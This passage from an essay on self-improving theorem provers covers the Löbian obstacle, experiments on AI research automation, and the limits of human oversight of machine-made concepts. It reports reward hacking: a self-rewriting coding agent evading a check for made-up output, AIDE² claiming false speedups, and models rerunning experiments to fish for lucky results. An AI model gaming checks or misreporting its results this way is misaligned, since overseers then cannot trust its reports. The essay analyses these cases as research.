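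In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued more broadly that most human ability lies in civilization's accumulated tools and knowledge, not in individual brains. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since its discoveries provide better instruments and methods for later research. Yet in his view, scientific progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing resources. In the returns model, this would put k at or below 0.

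Yudkowsky had answered this kind of argument in 2013. People have reinvested the benefits of agriculture, science and computers in many ways, he argued, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or rewrite the basic algorithms in them. An AI could do the equivalent. This reply is reasonable for Good's machine, which redesigns itself, but much weaker for a prover that only extends its library, because mathematicians have been extending theirs for centuries. Chollet's evidence is therefore most relevant to the kind of improvement that new definitions provide.

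Still, mathematicians may have advanced more slowly than a machine would, because each new mathematician has to spend years learning the existing library, while a trained network can be copied. Chollet's view that mathematics was advancing little faster than in 1920 is also hard to defend after the results of 2026, although those results came more from better models than from a new vocabulary.

He also argues that when one part of a system improves quickly, other parts become bottlenecks. Suppose proof search takes 80% of the computing in each generation and training takes the rest. Even if the library eliminated all the computing spent on search, each generation would run only five times as fast. Further progress would then have to come from better training.

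### A better library and a better learner

A prover can improve by building a better library to work from or by becoming a better learner, which gets more out of whatever material it has. The experiments from axioms change very little about the learner. Ota and colleagues trained a new network in each generation and kept only the library. Minimo kept training its network without changing the library. Both used a training method that people wrote and that stayed the same throughout.

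A library can still help the learner, as it did when the Peano agent trained on old solutions rewritten with its new tactics. EvoAbstract went further by storing parts of the system's own method for judging which concepts to develop, but this brought no clear overall benefit.

Language-model systems now train and rewrite other AI systems directly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the final stages of a smaller model's training by itself. In July 2026, the startup Weco released AIDE², in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another agent's code and outperformed a version that engineers had tuned for two years. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a survey from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds that AIDE² produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on unfamiliar tasks. But the survey found no public evidence that an improved version of AIDE² or any other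 system was better at making the next improvement.

The same survey discusses an index that OpenAI introduced to measure how well its models can contribute to AI research. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and its predecessor 41.7%. This is a large gain in one generation, but a model can contribute much more to research while the pace of improvement still depends mainly on other factors. In June 2026, Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not been achieved but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

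### The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting a successor

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would use proofs to improve the learner itself. The program contains a description of its own code, axioms about its hardware and environment, and a measure of success. While it works, part of it searches for a proof that changing its code now would lead to a better expected result than continuing the search, which might turn up an even better change. It makes the change only when it finds such a proof.

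*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese article on self-improvement research, explains that this requirement is almost impossible to meet in real engineering. Researchers now usually test whether a change helps. Tests are easier to obtain than proofs, but also easier to cheat. The article mentions that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, got around a check for made-up output, and that AIDE² produced false speed improvements. It also reports that hidden tests worked better against this than instructions not to cheat.

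Even a system that could find the necessary proofs would face a logical difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a system reasons with a set of axioms T, and wants to hand over to a successor that also uses T. The successor will take an action whenever it proves that the action is safe. To approve this in advance, the system needs to know that such proofs can be trusted. For every statement P of the form "this action is safe", it would have to prove in T:

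If T proves P, then P is true.

Löb's theorem of 1955 states that a formal system T with enough arithmetic can prove the sentence "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. This follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If T proves the sentence, then T with "not P" added as an axiom proves that T does not prove P, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T with "not P" must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

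A blanket approval of the successor would therefore require a proof in T that every action is safe, including obviously dangerous ones. The system could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers have proposed partial solutions, such as reasoning with probabilities, but a Gödel machine that met its own standard in practice would still need the proofs.

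A prover that only grows its library avoids the obstacle. Nobody has to trust the next generation's network, because the same proof checker examines everything it finds. The obstacle returns only if the system is to replace the checker. The formal consistency proof for Lean's kernel shows what this involves, since it has to assume that a version of set theory is consistent.

A growing library is an unusually safe form of self-improvement in terms of correctness. But the proof checker can't verify that the new library is better than the old one, so a prover's score can still rise without its mathematics getting better.

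### Do gains in mathematics carry over to AI research?

A better prover would lead to better AI in general only if its abilities helped with AI research. Some of that research can be checked almost as strictly as a proof. For example, a system can prove that a new piece of code gives the same result as the old one, then time both. Much of the rest depends on noisy experiments and on choosing the right question.

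*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours to match the gains from a recently published method it had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of those gains on a generous reading, but only 15% at equal training time, because it slowed training down. The method also seemed to copy existing techniques. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

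Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported results that benefited from chance. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. This doesn't work with a proof checker, because repeating a failed proof doesn't make it valid.

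Newer models whose training data probably included the paper did better, but still didn't match its results. So carrying out an idea is part of the difficulty, along with coming up with it. This was a test of one method, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found much stronger performance when success was easy to measure. In its eight tasks, a model designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing power used, has doubled only about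 every 15 months.

Each task came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the method of calculating it on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. An older model's efficiency fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had access to the scores. Still, one would expect such drops if the models depend on clear feedback.

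Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for experiments with a component that didn't exist in the literature. They found none among 540 final submissions by models or about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions had none either and mostly combined known components, so the result may reflect the kind of task more than a limit of the models.

The choice of what to work on is harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement between people is 77%. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to measuring interestingness.

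All of these experiments used general language models, so they don't show what a prover with a self-made vocabulary could do for AI research. They do suggest that success in mathematics isn't enough for AI research. In the same year that models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped prove major theorems, two of those models could not reinvent one training method. DreamProver's lemmas about machine learning theory helped it prove theorems about learning, which is different from training a better model.

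Even so, small changes in such estimates can have large effects on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the estimated probability that better research judgment alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in leading laboratories as it does on their small tasks.

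### When people can't follow the concepts

A fast-growing library would also be hard for people to oversee. Suppose mathematicians know the 100 results that the prover in the returns model starts with, and can study ten more per generation. With k = 0, they keep up. With k = 1, they have studied 77% of the library after ten generations and 60% after fifteen. With k = 2, they have studied a third after ten generations and about one result in 6,500 after fifteen. The proof checker could accept every entry, but that wouldn't show people what the entries are about.

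As the Riemann hypothesis example showed, people can rely on a theorem without understanding the definitions in its proof. The same would hold for a safety claim about an AI system if the claim used only terms that people had already checked. The danger is greater if the system also defines the claim's terms, because a proof that a successor is "safe" has little value when nobody has understood the system's definition of "safe". In principle, people can always replace the new terms with old ones, but the result may be far too long to read.

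People would also lose some control over the direction of research. A prover that chooses its next conjectures in its own vocabulary may pursue questions that nobody can evaluate, or neglect ones that matter to people, even if it never makes a false statement.

The forum post *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* expresses the hope that formal mathematics will make the motives of AI systems easier to analyze. Its author also worries because they can't see a limit to what superhuman mathematical reasoning might achieve, including designing systems that pursue goals in the real world.

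Axiom plans to translate formal proofs back into ordinary language so that mathematicians can use what the machine finds. This could help a great deal, but a proof checker can't certify the explanation. A model could explain a concept clearly and convincingly but depart from the formal definition in some important case. People could look for such errors by reading the explanation, predicting which examples fit the concept, and comparing their answers with the definition. FERMAT's definitions already include code for testing examples, so this would be easy to try for concepts about numbers. It would be much harder for something like a chain of theta lifts, because few people could work out even one example by hand.
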